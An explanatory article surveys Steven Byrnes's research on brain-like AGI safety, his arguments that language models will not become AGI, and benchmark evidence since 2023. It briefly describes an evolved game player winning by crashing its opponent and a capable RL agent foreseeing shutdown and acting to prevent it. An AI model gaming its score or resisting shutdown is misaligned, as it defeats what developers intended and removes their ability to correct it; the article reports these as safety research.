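# Brain-like AGI safety as an alternative to safety research on language models

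## What brain-like AGI is and how the research began

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would run on the same main learning and planning algorithms as the human brain. A few researchers study how people could use such a system without losing control of it. The most prominent is Steven Byrnes, a Boston physicist at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California. Most technical research on AI safety now concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Byrnes studies brain-like AGI instead because he expects the most dangerous AI to come from reinforcement learning (RL), a different family of algorithms in which a program learns to act to get more of a numerical reward.

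The term "AGI" has many meanings, and Byrnes uses a demanding one: AI that can figure things out and complete long, ambitious projects without human help. His test case, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), is a system that, on its own, writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it over years to a billion dollars of annual revenue. In his view, LLMs fall far short of that. If humans were like LLMs, he suggests, we could each do narrow parts of running a company, but we would need angels to keep giving us tasks and holding the larger project together. He doesn't say exactly where AGI begins, and doesn't think it's worth specifying.

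It is hard to see why the family of algorithms should matter so much without knowing how each kind of system learns. A program that plays tic-tac-toe can illustrate most of this.

### Learning by imitation

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with a vast amount of human writing, cut into short pieces called tokens. The network takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The procedure is designed to reduce the loss, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right token.

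Suppose the writing consists of records of tic-tac-toe games between people, and a player took the centre square in one of them. If the network gave that move a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39, and if later adjustments raise the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. After enough games, the network's probabilities roughly match how often people make each move. To make the network play, an engineer gives it the game so far and uses its prediction of the next move as its move. Because no step in this procedure rewards winning, the network plays well to the extent that the people in the records did, and it reproduces their blunders.

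Byrnes calls this imitative learning. He describes its last step, in which a prediction becomes an action, as "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

*Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) describes the later stages of LLM training, though Byrnes warns that LLM alignment isn't his main area of expertise. Developers first do more imitation, this time on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning). Then they apply RL or something close to it. The reward can come from a person who picks the better of two answers, an automatic checker that runs the code or compares the result with an answer key, or a second LLM that grades the work against written criteria. A current chatbot is therefore the product of both imitation and RL-like training, and how much each contributes matters for Byrnes's whole position.

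### Learning from reward

Without game records, an RL agent starts with more or less random moves and learns from a reward function, a piece of code that outputs a number at each moment. For tic-tac-toe, the programmer might write +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

The trouble is that the reward comes only at the end of the game, and it isn't obvious which of the earlier moves deserves the credit. Many RL systems deal with this by splitting the agent into an actor, which proposes moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given position. Engineers call that estimate the position's value, *V*. After each move and the opponent's reply, the agent computes a surprise:

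δ = *r* + *V*(new position) − *V*(old position)

where *r* is any reward that has just arrived. Say the critic valued the old position at 0.2, the agent took a corner, and the critic values the resulting position at 0.6. Nobody has won yet, so *r* is 0 and δ is 0.4: the corner worked out better than the critic had estimated. The critic now moves its old estimate a little way towards the new one (with a step of one tenth, from 0.2 to 0.24), and the actor becomes slightly more likely to take the corner next time. Over thousands of games the value of winning spreads backwards, from the last move to the opening.

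An agent like this can learn without knowing what its moves lead to. If it also learns a world model, it can predict what the board will look like after it places a cross in a given square, and where the opponent will probably block. The agent can then have the critic value the predicted position and reject the move without playing it. This is called planning, or search, and the combination of all these parts is called actor-critic model-based RL. Byrnes thinks the brain runs some version of it in which the actor proposes thoughts as well as actions.

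A world model also learns by prediction, so the two kinds of system can look alike, but they use their predictions differently. If the agent's world model correctly predicts that a careless opponent will leave the winning square open, the agent uses that prediction to win. A network that has only learned to imitate would play the careless move itself, because it acts by outputting what it predicts.

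Continual learning means lasting change in what a system knows and can do, as it works, with no separate training phase. Engineers usually train a game program, freeze its weights and then put it to use, so an opening that beats the program once will keep beating it. Similarly, an LLM can use what is in the current conversation, but its weights don't change as a result. People learn continually, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to do so as well. He points out that this makes it harder to check, because developers would have to keep pausing the system to re-examine knowledge and desires that had changed since the last inspection.

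Of these parts, Byrnes focuses mostly on the reward function, and a real tic-tac-toe program shows why. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, an FAQ he published in July 2026, takes the example from a 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. A graduate student used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves programs by trial and selection, to produce a player for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. (Evolutionary search isn't RL in the strict sense, but it also pushes up a score that someone has written as code.) The resulting player requested moves so far away that the opposing program crashed, and the player won by default. The score counted wins, so it included this one, regardless of what the student had intended when writing the code.

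### What "brain-like" covers

Byrnes uses "brain-like AGI" to mean an AGI that works by the same main algorithmic ingredients as human intelligence, whether its makers copied them from the brain or found them independently. He guesses that these ingredients are a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which runs a form of actor-critic model-based RL that nobody has yet invented, and a reward function that comes from older structures, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In people, this reward function makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. The abstract of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, his main work, traces every human desire, including the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the reward function. A programmer who built a brain-like AGI would also have to give it a reward function but could choose any, so the system could be entirely brain-like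 in this sense and have motives unlike any human's.

Whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular person's brain and simulating it on a computer, therefore falls outside the definition. An emulation would start with that person's memories and motives, whereas a brain-like AGI would have to learn what it knows, and its motives would depend on the reward function that somebody wrote. The definition doesn't require spiking neurons either. Real neurons signal to one another in brief electrical pulses, but Byrnes cares about the algorithm that the pulses carry out, and a program could perhaps carry out the same algorithm with ordinary arithmetic on ordinary chips. Whether such a system would feel anything is a real question, but Byrnes leaves consciousness out of the definition, which concerns how the system learns and what it can do.

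Some researchers hold that intelligence depends on having a body. Byrnes takes a middle position. He thinks an AGI needs some way to act, even if it can only call up a particular book and open it at a particular passage, but that it doesn't need limbs. He cites the writer Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), who had quadriplegia all his life and became an acclaimed author and poet. He adds that if some feature of bodies, such as hormones, did prove essential, programmers could simulate it or give the AGI a robot. The second reply seems stronger. Nolan's life shows that a mind can do without most voluntary movement, but he still had senses, hunger and hormones, which are what many defenders of embodiment have in mind.

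### Why Atari and Go, and not chatbots

During the 2010s, RL agents learned to play Atari games and Go, in some cases better than any human. Byrnes thinks that, for safety purposes, brain-like AGI has more in common with those agents than with the LLMs of the 2020s. He calls LLMs and RL agents ["profoundly different algorithm classes"](#) and warns against extrapolating from one to the other.

Brain-like AGI and LLMs differ in where their purposeful behaviour comes from. Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games, chess and Go using a learned world model. If its reward function always returned zero, he writes, it would produce random outputs forever and wouldn't start fighting for justice. An LLM that has only been through imitative training has never received a reward, but it can still write a decent plea for justice because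 it learned to predict the pleas people wrote. If this is right, the good behaviour of chatbots is weak evidence about how an agent would behave if all its aims came from a reward function.

The line between systems that learn by imitation and systems that learn by RL is not sharp. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating the moves of strong human players, and only its successor did without them. LLMs, meanwhile, have come to rely more on RL. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* repeats an old comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which prediction is the cake, supervised learning the icing and RL the cherry on top, but it adds that RL may take up a larger share of the computing power for LLMs that work as agents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a "massive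 shift" from ever more text prediction, the approach of 2018 to 2023, to large amounts of RL on top of it.

Byrnes answers in another July 2026 post, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. According to one reader's summary of a central point, imitation teaches a network something with every token, while RL needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. Computing power spent on RL is therefore a poor measure of how much of an LLM's ability came from RL. That seems a fair point, but it makes the classification a matter of degree, and the degree could change. If RL became the main source of LLMs' abilities, Byrnes's two classes would start to merge, and his worries about RL agents would apply to LLMs as well.

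### A threat to prepare for

Byrnes isn't trying to build brain-like AGI, and he would prefer that nobody build it yet. He compares his work to earthquake safety rather than rocket safety. Rocket safety is part of an effort to launch rockets, whereas people who work on earthquake safety don't want an earthquake but think one may come anyway, and they want buildings to survive it. The comparison is imperfect because brain-like AGI, unlike an earthquake, will exist only if researchers choose to develop it.

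Byrnes does try to influence that choice. In his FAQ, he says it is bad to make RL and search systems more powerful at present, and he urges the people who do so to work out how such systems could be used safely, if they can be at all. He opposes this work until someone finds a much better plan for making these systems friendly. He also draws a comparison with rockets. Space travel means strapping people to a thousand tons of burning fuel, and we do it anyway, but enthusiasts and sceptics alike have reason to learn all the ways it can kill the crew.

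Byrnes is preparing for a scenario in which a future group develops brain-like RL. At first, its members work as RL researchers always have. They try an obvious reward function, watch the agent misbehave, switch it off, fix the problem and try again. At some level of capability this loop breaks down, because an agent that plans well can foresee being switched off and act to prevent it. If the developers notice the problem in time, they may search the literature for a reward function and training environment that still work at that level, and Byrnes wants them to find one. A lot has to go right for his work to matter in this way, starting with the developers noticing the problem and looking for a solution. At the end of 2025, he still described the problem as unsolved.

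### From hobby to full-time research

Byrnes came to the subject from outside AI. He earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley and worked from 2015 to 2021 at Draper, a nonprofit research and development laboratory in the Boston area. He began studying AGI safety in 2019 and blogged about it, fitting both around his job and children. In March 2021 he went full-time, on a one-year grant from Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery. In his announcement, he said he planned to immerse himself in current thinking about what algorithm the brain runs and apply what he learned to AGI safety. He also hoped neuroscientists would ask what would happen if they succeeded. He has kept to the plan fairly closely, and the Astera Institute has supported him since August 2022.

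By then he had published *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the series of 15 blog posts that gave the field its name. He began releasing the posts weekly in January 2022. They assume no background. The first gives definitions and motivation, the next six are about neuroscience, and the remaining eight apply it to AGI and end with a list of open problems.

Byrnes has kept revising the series. In 2025 he turned it into a preprint of about 200 pages, because several people had told him they wanted to cite it but couldn't or wouldn't cite forum posts. In January 2026 he made his first big round of edits in 18 months, and he revised the series again in June 2026. The January changes include a fuller account of who in neuroscience agrees with him, and a warning against relying on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, to make brain-like AGI safe. He also added a section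 on whether LLMs have already solved the problem of AI that follows instructions to the letter but misses their point. He notes that LLMs are officially off-topic for the series, but that he keeps having to mention them in more and more places.

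## Why these researchers expect language models to fall short of AGI

If LLMs become AGI first, Byrnes will have spent years preparing for the wrong kind of system. He doesn't expect that to happen. His reasons, scattered over several posts and long exchanges with readers, come to roughly this:

1. LLMs get most of their abilities from imitative learning.
2. Imitative learning can copy what people know at a given time, but not the process by which they go on learning.
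3. Open-ended discovery, such as the creation of a new science, needs that process.
4. An AI that makes such discoveries will therefore need some other learning algorithm.

He holds this conclusion firmly but has not fully argued for it. In a comment on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he writes that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever", and adds that he is stating this opinion without defending it.

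### What RL adds to an LLM

The obvious objection to the claim about imitation is that AI companies now also train LLMs with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker gives the reward. Byrnes cites a guess that RLVR takes 20% of training compute and says the true share could be over half. He still thinks RLVR plays a much smaller role than imitation, comparing RLVR to an elephant and imitation to Mount Everest.

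Byrnes's theoretical argument is that RLVR supplies very little of the information that training puts into the network, perhaps only 0.01% by his estimate, even if it uses half the compute. A reader asked why companies would use a fifth of their compute on something so inefficient. Byrnes answered that the change is small but makes the model much better at things the companies care about. He also reworded a heading in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, replacing the claim that an hour of RL contributes far less to LLMs' capabilities with the claim that it conveys far less information, so the argument no longer bears directly on capabilities. Another reader noted that a working RL algorithm fits into about 500 lines of Python, so a general method of reasoning might take up very little information and still matter more than a great many facts.

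Byrnes also points out that the reasoning current LLMs write before they answer is still mostly readable. RL generally rewards the answer regardless of how the reasoning is worded, so heavy RL should let the wording drift towards gibberish. This readability seems like weak evidence to me, because an LLM carries its reasoning forward largely by writing tokens, and ordinary language may be good for that.

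Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with the same models after RLVR, using Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights and a Llama model of 8 billion on six sets of maths problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts got it right (pass@*k*). The RLVR models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the score on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score over 256 attempts fell.

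Lucky guesses could explain this, so the researchers read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems solved in one of the easier sets. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

They did add new ones by training a small model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. DeepSeek's engineers had used large-scale RL to make R1 reason well, and Byrnes counts imitating the output of an RL-trained model as RL, so the result doesn't clearly favour him even though the small model learned by imitation. It also doesn't show how much of R1's skill came from its RL and how much from its larger base model.

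Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match RL without any training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. This differs from raising the probability of each token to the fourth power. Suppose one possible answer starts with A and has probability 0.4, while two start with B and have probability 0.3 each. A program that picks one token at a time is more likely to start with B (0.6 against 0.4), even if it applies the fourth power to each token's probability. Power sampling is more likely to start with A, because 0.4⁴ is 0.0256 and the two B answers together come to 0.0162. There are too many possible answers to list, so the program writes a draft, rewrites it from a random point, and keeps or discards the new version based on the probabilities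 the network assigns to the two drafts.

| Model and test | Base model | Power sampling | RL on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, coding | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, maths | 40.0% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, coding | 21.3% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling needed nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The Qwen results are impressive. The Phi results are less informative, because RL barely improved that model's maths and made its coding worse, so RL was an easy baseline to beat.

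In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model by activating mechanisms the base model already had, at moments determined by the reasoning model. This recovered roughly 76% of performance for RL-trained models and much less for models trained on another model's reasoning. Byrnes's default picture is similar. He thinks an LLM learns from human text that one can backtrack or re-examine an assumption, and RLVR mainly teaches it when to do so.

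Other researchers report the opposite. Liu and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA claimed in 2025 that prolonged RL let models solve problems that the base model failed on regardless of the number of attempts. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to Yue and colleagues' question, at least for RL that follows a curriculum. Byrnes is open to the NVIDIA claim but doesn't think the paper proves it. He points out that its graphs stop at 256 attempts, and he offers another explanation. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is 10⁻²⁰, so no practical number of attempts would be likely to produce a success. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. Byrnes wouldn't call that a new solution path. He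 may be right, but the improvement still matters to someone who wants the problem solved, because the model now often succeeds where it practically never did before.

Byrnes also proposes measuring how much imitation and RL each contribute in bits, as log₂ of the ratio of the probability of success after that training to the probability before it. In his made-up example, imitation takes a model from 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance that random output would succeed, to 0.1%, which is 322 bits. RL then takes it from 0.1% to 90%, which is 10 bits. In the 20-step problem, RL would contribute about 65 bits, though he notes that random output would also do worse on long problems. I think this measure overstates imitation's contribution, because many of its bits come from learning to write readable language instead of random tokens.

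All of this evidence is getting old. Levoso, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, objects that RL is a growing share of LLM training, which should make Byrnes less confident that the older papers will stay relevant. Byrnes concedes that they are out of date and tested open models rather than the best ones. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides some newer evidence for his view. It reports that two recent base models, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, can solve difficult tasks without worked examples, although they rarely succeed on a given attempt. However, developers may now include reasoning written by RL-trained models in the training text of base models. If so, a base model's success no longer shows what it learned from human writing.

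Critics have also questioned whether RLVR is really RL. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual set-up, which treats the text so far as the whole state of the world, makes the problem so simple that it hardly needs RL methods. Byrnes contrasts RLVR with AlphaZero, which in training runs of up to 72 hours surpassed everything people had worked out about chess and Go over centuries. He says RLVR adjusts a body of ideas that the LLM took from people, though he doesn't rule out RL doing more in future.

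### Copying a learner

In March 2026, Byrnes made a second argument, that a network can't acquire the ability to learn continually by imitating something that has it. This argument would still apply if RL played a much larger role.

Byrnes imagines the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, playing Breakout. It starts with random weights and improves over a million steps, while a transformer (the type of network inside an LLM) learns to predict its moves. An engineer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. The transformer may copy the skill it saw. But over another ten million moves, the deep Q network could find strategies it had never used before, and Byrnes says the transformer would not. The deep Q network improves because its code keeps changing its weights. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of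 such changes with fixed weights, using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs.

He says the same of people. An LLM can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe learns during that month, at least not in a way that would also work for someone who spends years developing a field absent from the training data.

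Byrnes agrees that a good enough imitator would presumably imitate learning too. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program, would eventually identify the deep Q algorithm and run it, but it needs an imaginary computer with unlimited power. Training a transformer can only find the closest match among what a transformer can compute, and searching through large learning algorithms by running each one would take far too much computation. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it, in which case the results come from the algorithm rather than from imitation.

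Some researchers claim to have produced a counterexample. In "algorithm distillation", introduced by Laskin and colleagues in 2022, a transformer trains on recordings of RL agents as they improve, and supposedly learns how to improve. Byrnes thinks this literature confuses learning a task with learning how to learn. If you watch a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss and then beat it in two yourself, you did better because you had learned about the boss. He suggests ending the recordings before the agents have finished improving, then checking whether the transformer gets better than anything it saw. A reader who cited a later paper as evidence eventually conceded that its graph didn't show this.

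Another reader trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, and the reader reported that the network kept learning up to step 100. If this result is correct, a network can imitate a small learner. However, the method only tracks a count and an average for each machine, which is far less information than a deep Q network's weights contain. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with an enormous memory could in principle imitate a large learner, but he doubts that training would ever find the right settings.

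Byrnes intended the March argument to be narrow. He warns readers not to conclude from it that LLMs are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also sets aside whether companies could turn LLM training into a real continual learning algorithm, though he believes they can't. In the comments he extends the argument to RL, since a network trained by RL and then run with frozen weights would face the same impossible task. The studies of RLVR are therefore less decisive for his forecast than they look.

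### New ideas in a fixed network

Byrnes accepts that an LLM's context window, the text it has available at one time, can substitute for a few steps of weight updates, as von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2022. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that much longer contexts might be enough. Byrnes thinks Amodei is mistaking a failure to build new knowledge for a failure to keep track of information. He says no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

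He supports this with another thought experiment, in which an LLM is trained on text without any trace of linear algebra, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A transformer processes its input through a fixed number of layers, and information within one pass moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so it can build only so many new ideas on top of one another before it must output a token.

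One of his critics replied that each token an LLM generates goes back in at the bottom layer. An LLM could work out what a matrix is, write itself a clear explanation, and use that explanation in the next pass. RL could reward it for writing explanations that its lower layers can use. Engineers could also train for this directly by letting an LLM take notes after one task and rewarding it for its results on both that task and the next.

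Byrnes replied that the notes only make the textbook longer. The network has to make sense of all the text from scratch on each pass, with unchanged weights, and if it doesn't yet understand linear algebra, it won't write the explanation it needs. A human student's notes help her because her brain has changed in the meantime. The critic agreed that current models would fail the test and became a little less optimistic about future ones, but still thought that notes that would work might exist.

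I find Byrnes's case fairly convincing for a whole new branch of mathematics, but he doesn't show how small a set of new ideas must be for notes to be enough. Nobody has run the experiment, although it would be possible in principle and we would learn more from it than from more argument.

The critic's other reply seems stronger to me. Fully automating AI research might not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because LLMs already know statistics, programming and machine learning, and plenty of useful work remains within those fields. Another reader worried that, ten years ago, the same reasoning would have ruled out LLMs that can do eight hours of a software engineer's work, since an engineer has to learn an unfamiliar codebase along the way. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning. He estimates that a person would have to read day and night for a century to read as much code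 as an LLM has, and he thinks such a person could do the job by recombining familiar ideas. He may be right, but this makes his position hard to test with ordinary tasks, because he can attribute any success to recombination.

Better measurements would help, because a conventional test score combines how well a system performs at the start with how much it improves with experience. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures the two separately and checks whether the improvement lasts when the environment changes.

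### The sealed box

Amodei has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes takes this literally and imagines sealing the datacentre, giving its inhabitants a virtual world, and letting them run for the equivalent of 100 years. He says that a real country of geniuses would have produced new sciences, new schools of philosophy and new ways of thinking about everything by the time we opened it. He thinks LLMs with fixed weights would not, however long their contexts.

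This follows from the textbook experiment. By the middle of the century, the inhabitants' notes would amount to a textbook on a subject absent from their training data. If an LLM can't understand and extend such a book, it can't do the next fifty years of work either. The length of time matters because people can't develop much new understanding in a minute, so Byrnes accepts that LLMs might match what human geniuses could do in one sealed minute.

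One reader objected that people need data too, since babies shut in a box for a hundred years wouldn't even learn to speak. But Byrnes argues that humanity as a whole developed language, mathematics and a global economy without examples to copy. Both have a point, because early humans had no textbooks but could find their mistakes by testing ideas against the physical world. A virtual world allows such tests only for the things its designers simulated, so even human geniuses in one would probably produce more new mathematics than new chemistry.

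Mathematics is also where LLMs have recently produced new results. Byrnes replies that mathematicians who study these results can quickly fit them into concepts they already have. He is thinking mainly of the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. He contrasts this with the two centuries in which mathematicians built up number theory from almost nothing. But this compares single results with the work of a community over generations, and most human mathematicians would fall short by that standard too. The comparison supports his claim about the sealed century, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't do the work of an ordinary researcher, or run a company, which is the test he sets for AGI.

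### Learning by retraining

The case of the LLMs in the box is different if they can change their own weights. They could work for a few months, train on their best results and repeat the process. One reader noted that if a context held ten million tokens, about as much as a talkative person says in a year, a model could learn a job in context and its developers could train that knowledge into its weights at the next training run. In February 2026, Sakana, a Japanese AI company, published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of weight changes for an LLM.

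Byrnes called such ideas cool but said they aren't what he means by continual learning. The March argument doesn't rule them out, however. If code keeps gathering data and updating weights, the learning comes from that code and not from imitation, and he left open whether such a system could work. To rule it out, he also has to believe that LLMs in a closed system can't invent useful concepts and then train those concepts into themselves. A reader cited a newly published mathematics system as evidence against this belief. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for millennia without one. He then left the argument, saying time would tell.

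This is the weakest part of his case. Although people managed without Lean, engineers could put it in the box, and it would give the LLMs a reliable signal about which new ideas work, at least in mathematics. The harder problem is what the LLMs would do in philosophy or business, where no program can check the answer. Engineers also have to decide which parts of a working session are worth training on, and keep new training from damaging older abilities.

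The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies pay for RL environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. A middle possibility is that models will learn on the job, but slowly enough that a head start is worth paying for.

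If retraining does work, Byrnes would still be right that imitation alone wasn't enough and that another algorithm had to supply the learning. But that algorithm could be a loop that collects data and updates an LLM's weights, with no resemblance to the brain's actor, critic and reward function. The argument from imitation gives a reason to expect something beyond today's LLMs, but Byrnes needs his claims about the brain to predict what it will be.

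## How the forecast has fared since 2023

Since at least April 2023, Byrnes has publicly doubted that LLMs would become AGI, so there are now about three and a half years of progress to compare with what he said. The comparison is difficult because he has made few testable predictions and has since withdrawn the word that sounded most like one.

### From "plateau" to permanent weakness

A few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Byrnes published *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who expects LLMs to stop improving before they become transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically change the world. He said he was one but declined to argue for the view because, if his ideas about what powerful AI requires were right, spreading them could help someone build it sooner. In a footnote, he allowed for a weaker version, in which LLMs keep improving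 but so slowly that another kind of AI becomes transformative first.

The post was mostly about what follows if plateau-ists are right. Byrnes was annoyed by the common idea that AI would then be safe, since AI built some other way could be just as dangerous. He also thought the question mattered for policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a pause in training giant models. Byrnes thought a pause would probably be good if LLMs were the route to transformative AI, and probably counterproductive if they weren't. In the second case, researchers who couldn't build bigger models would work harder on better algorithms.

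His only dated predictions were that transformative AI wouldn't arrive in 2023, and probably not in 2024. Both were correct, but they were easy to get right. When a reader asked how well his view had predicted GPT-4, he answered that his forecasting record was basically nonexistent.

In December 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes still guessed that LLMs would plateau before AGI. He conceded that they hadn't yet, adding "any day now, right?" Two months later he said he had never had a strong opinion on how far they would get, but that if forced to guess, he would not have predicted their current abilities.

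In June 2026 he added a note to the top of the 2023 post, saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that each new version of the chess program Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet chess engines aren't going to take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others, and he thinks those others are important enough to stop LLMs from ever becoming transformative. In the discussion that followed, he made clear that "LLMs" includes any further RL the companies add, so a model that succeeded because of much more RL would still prove him wrong.

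Byrnes no longer predicts that LLM progress will plateau, which is partly a change of wording. His central claim, that LLMs won't become transformative, is the same as in 2023. *A Bear Case*, which another sceptic wrote when GPT-4.5 was new, also avoids predicting a plateau and says progress will continue without reaching AGI. But Byrnes has dropped a prediction that anyone could have checked by watching for a plateau.

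### What the tests measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could no longer detect a plateau or an acceleration.

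These results are evidence against the view that LLMs would lose track of a long task, but they are less of a problem for Byrnes, who thinks LLMs do such work by recombining familiar code. He adds that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and RL environments, especially for coding, and warns against generalising from coding to everything else.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what he says LLMs can't do. It puts a system into small, game-like environments without instructions, where it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation, reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is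 the software that connects a model to a test. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context, and the foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models.

Some of Byrnes's critics think that better software around an LLM could fix most of its remaining weaknesses, and on this test better handling of the context raised the score by 37 percentage points. Byrnes can reply that each game calls for only a few new ideas, which fit in a context window, and that he doubts LLMs can keep building new ideas on top of one another for months. That is consistent with what he said before the result. But scores on this test of coping with the unfamiliar rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months, and nothing he had written would have led a reader to expect that.

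Progress in mathematics has been about as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a problem collection from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of the difference.

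Earlier in the year, Byrnes had attributed LLMs' success at Olympiad problems to the tens of thousands of published examples and the limited number of techniques for solving them. This explanation is less convincing for Tier 4, where the problems are much closer to research and there are far fewer examples to learn from. He can still say that a person chose each problem and that a program can check its answer. A model can do very well on such problems without deciding which new concepts are worth having.

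AI research is a better test because Byrnes has made a definite claim about it. He thinks LLMs are, and always will be, worse than humans at the kind of research needed to invent a new AI paradigm. He expects them to help in the way that existing tools do, such as PyTorch for building neural networks and GitHub for sharing code.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If that is right, Claude already plays a role in research that GitHub doesn't. But people supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities.

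*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) is a rare outside check on the forecast. Kirgis and colleagues gave LLM agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is a very small sample, and it is consistent both with Byrnes's view that LLMs are good at the parts of research that resemble existing work and with the view that the agents need another year of development.

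### The billion-dollar company

Byrnes expected people to read too much into test scores. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he described enthusiasts who look at the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, and ask what could be left once LLMs pass it. His answer is his test case for AGI, the company with $1 billion of annual revenue.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, thinks AI has already passed a similar-sounding test. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang said now, then pointed out that "you didn't say forever". This test is much easier than Byrnes's, which requires a billion dollars of revenue from customers every year, because investors' excitement can make a company worth a billion dollars for a few weeks.

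Published experiments are on a far smaller scale. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), recorded in July by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, describes several: simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. An AI that has trouble running one café is still very far from running Byrnes's company. Wiblin says models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and he counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

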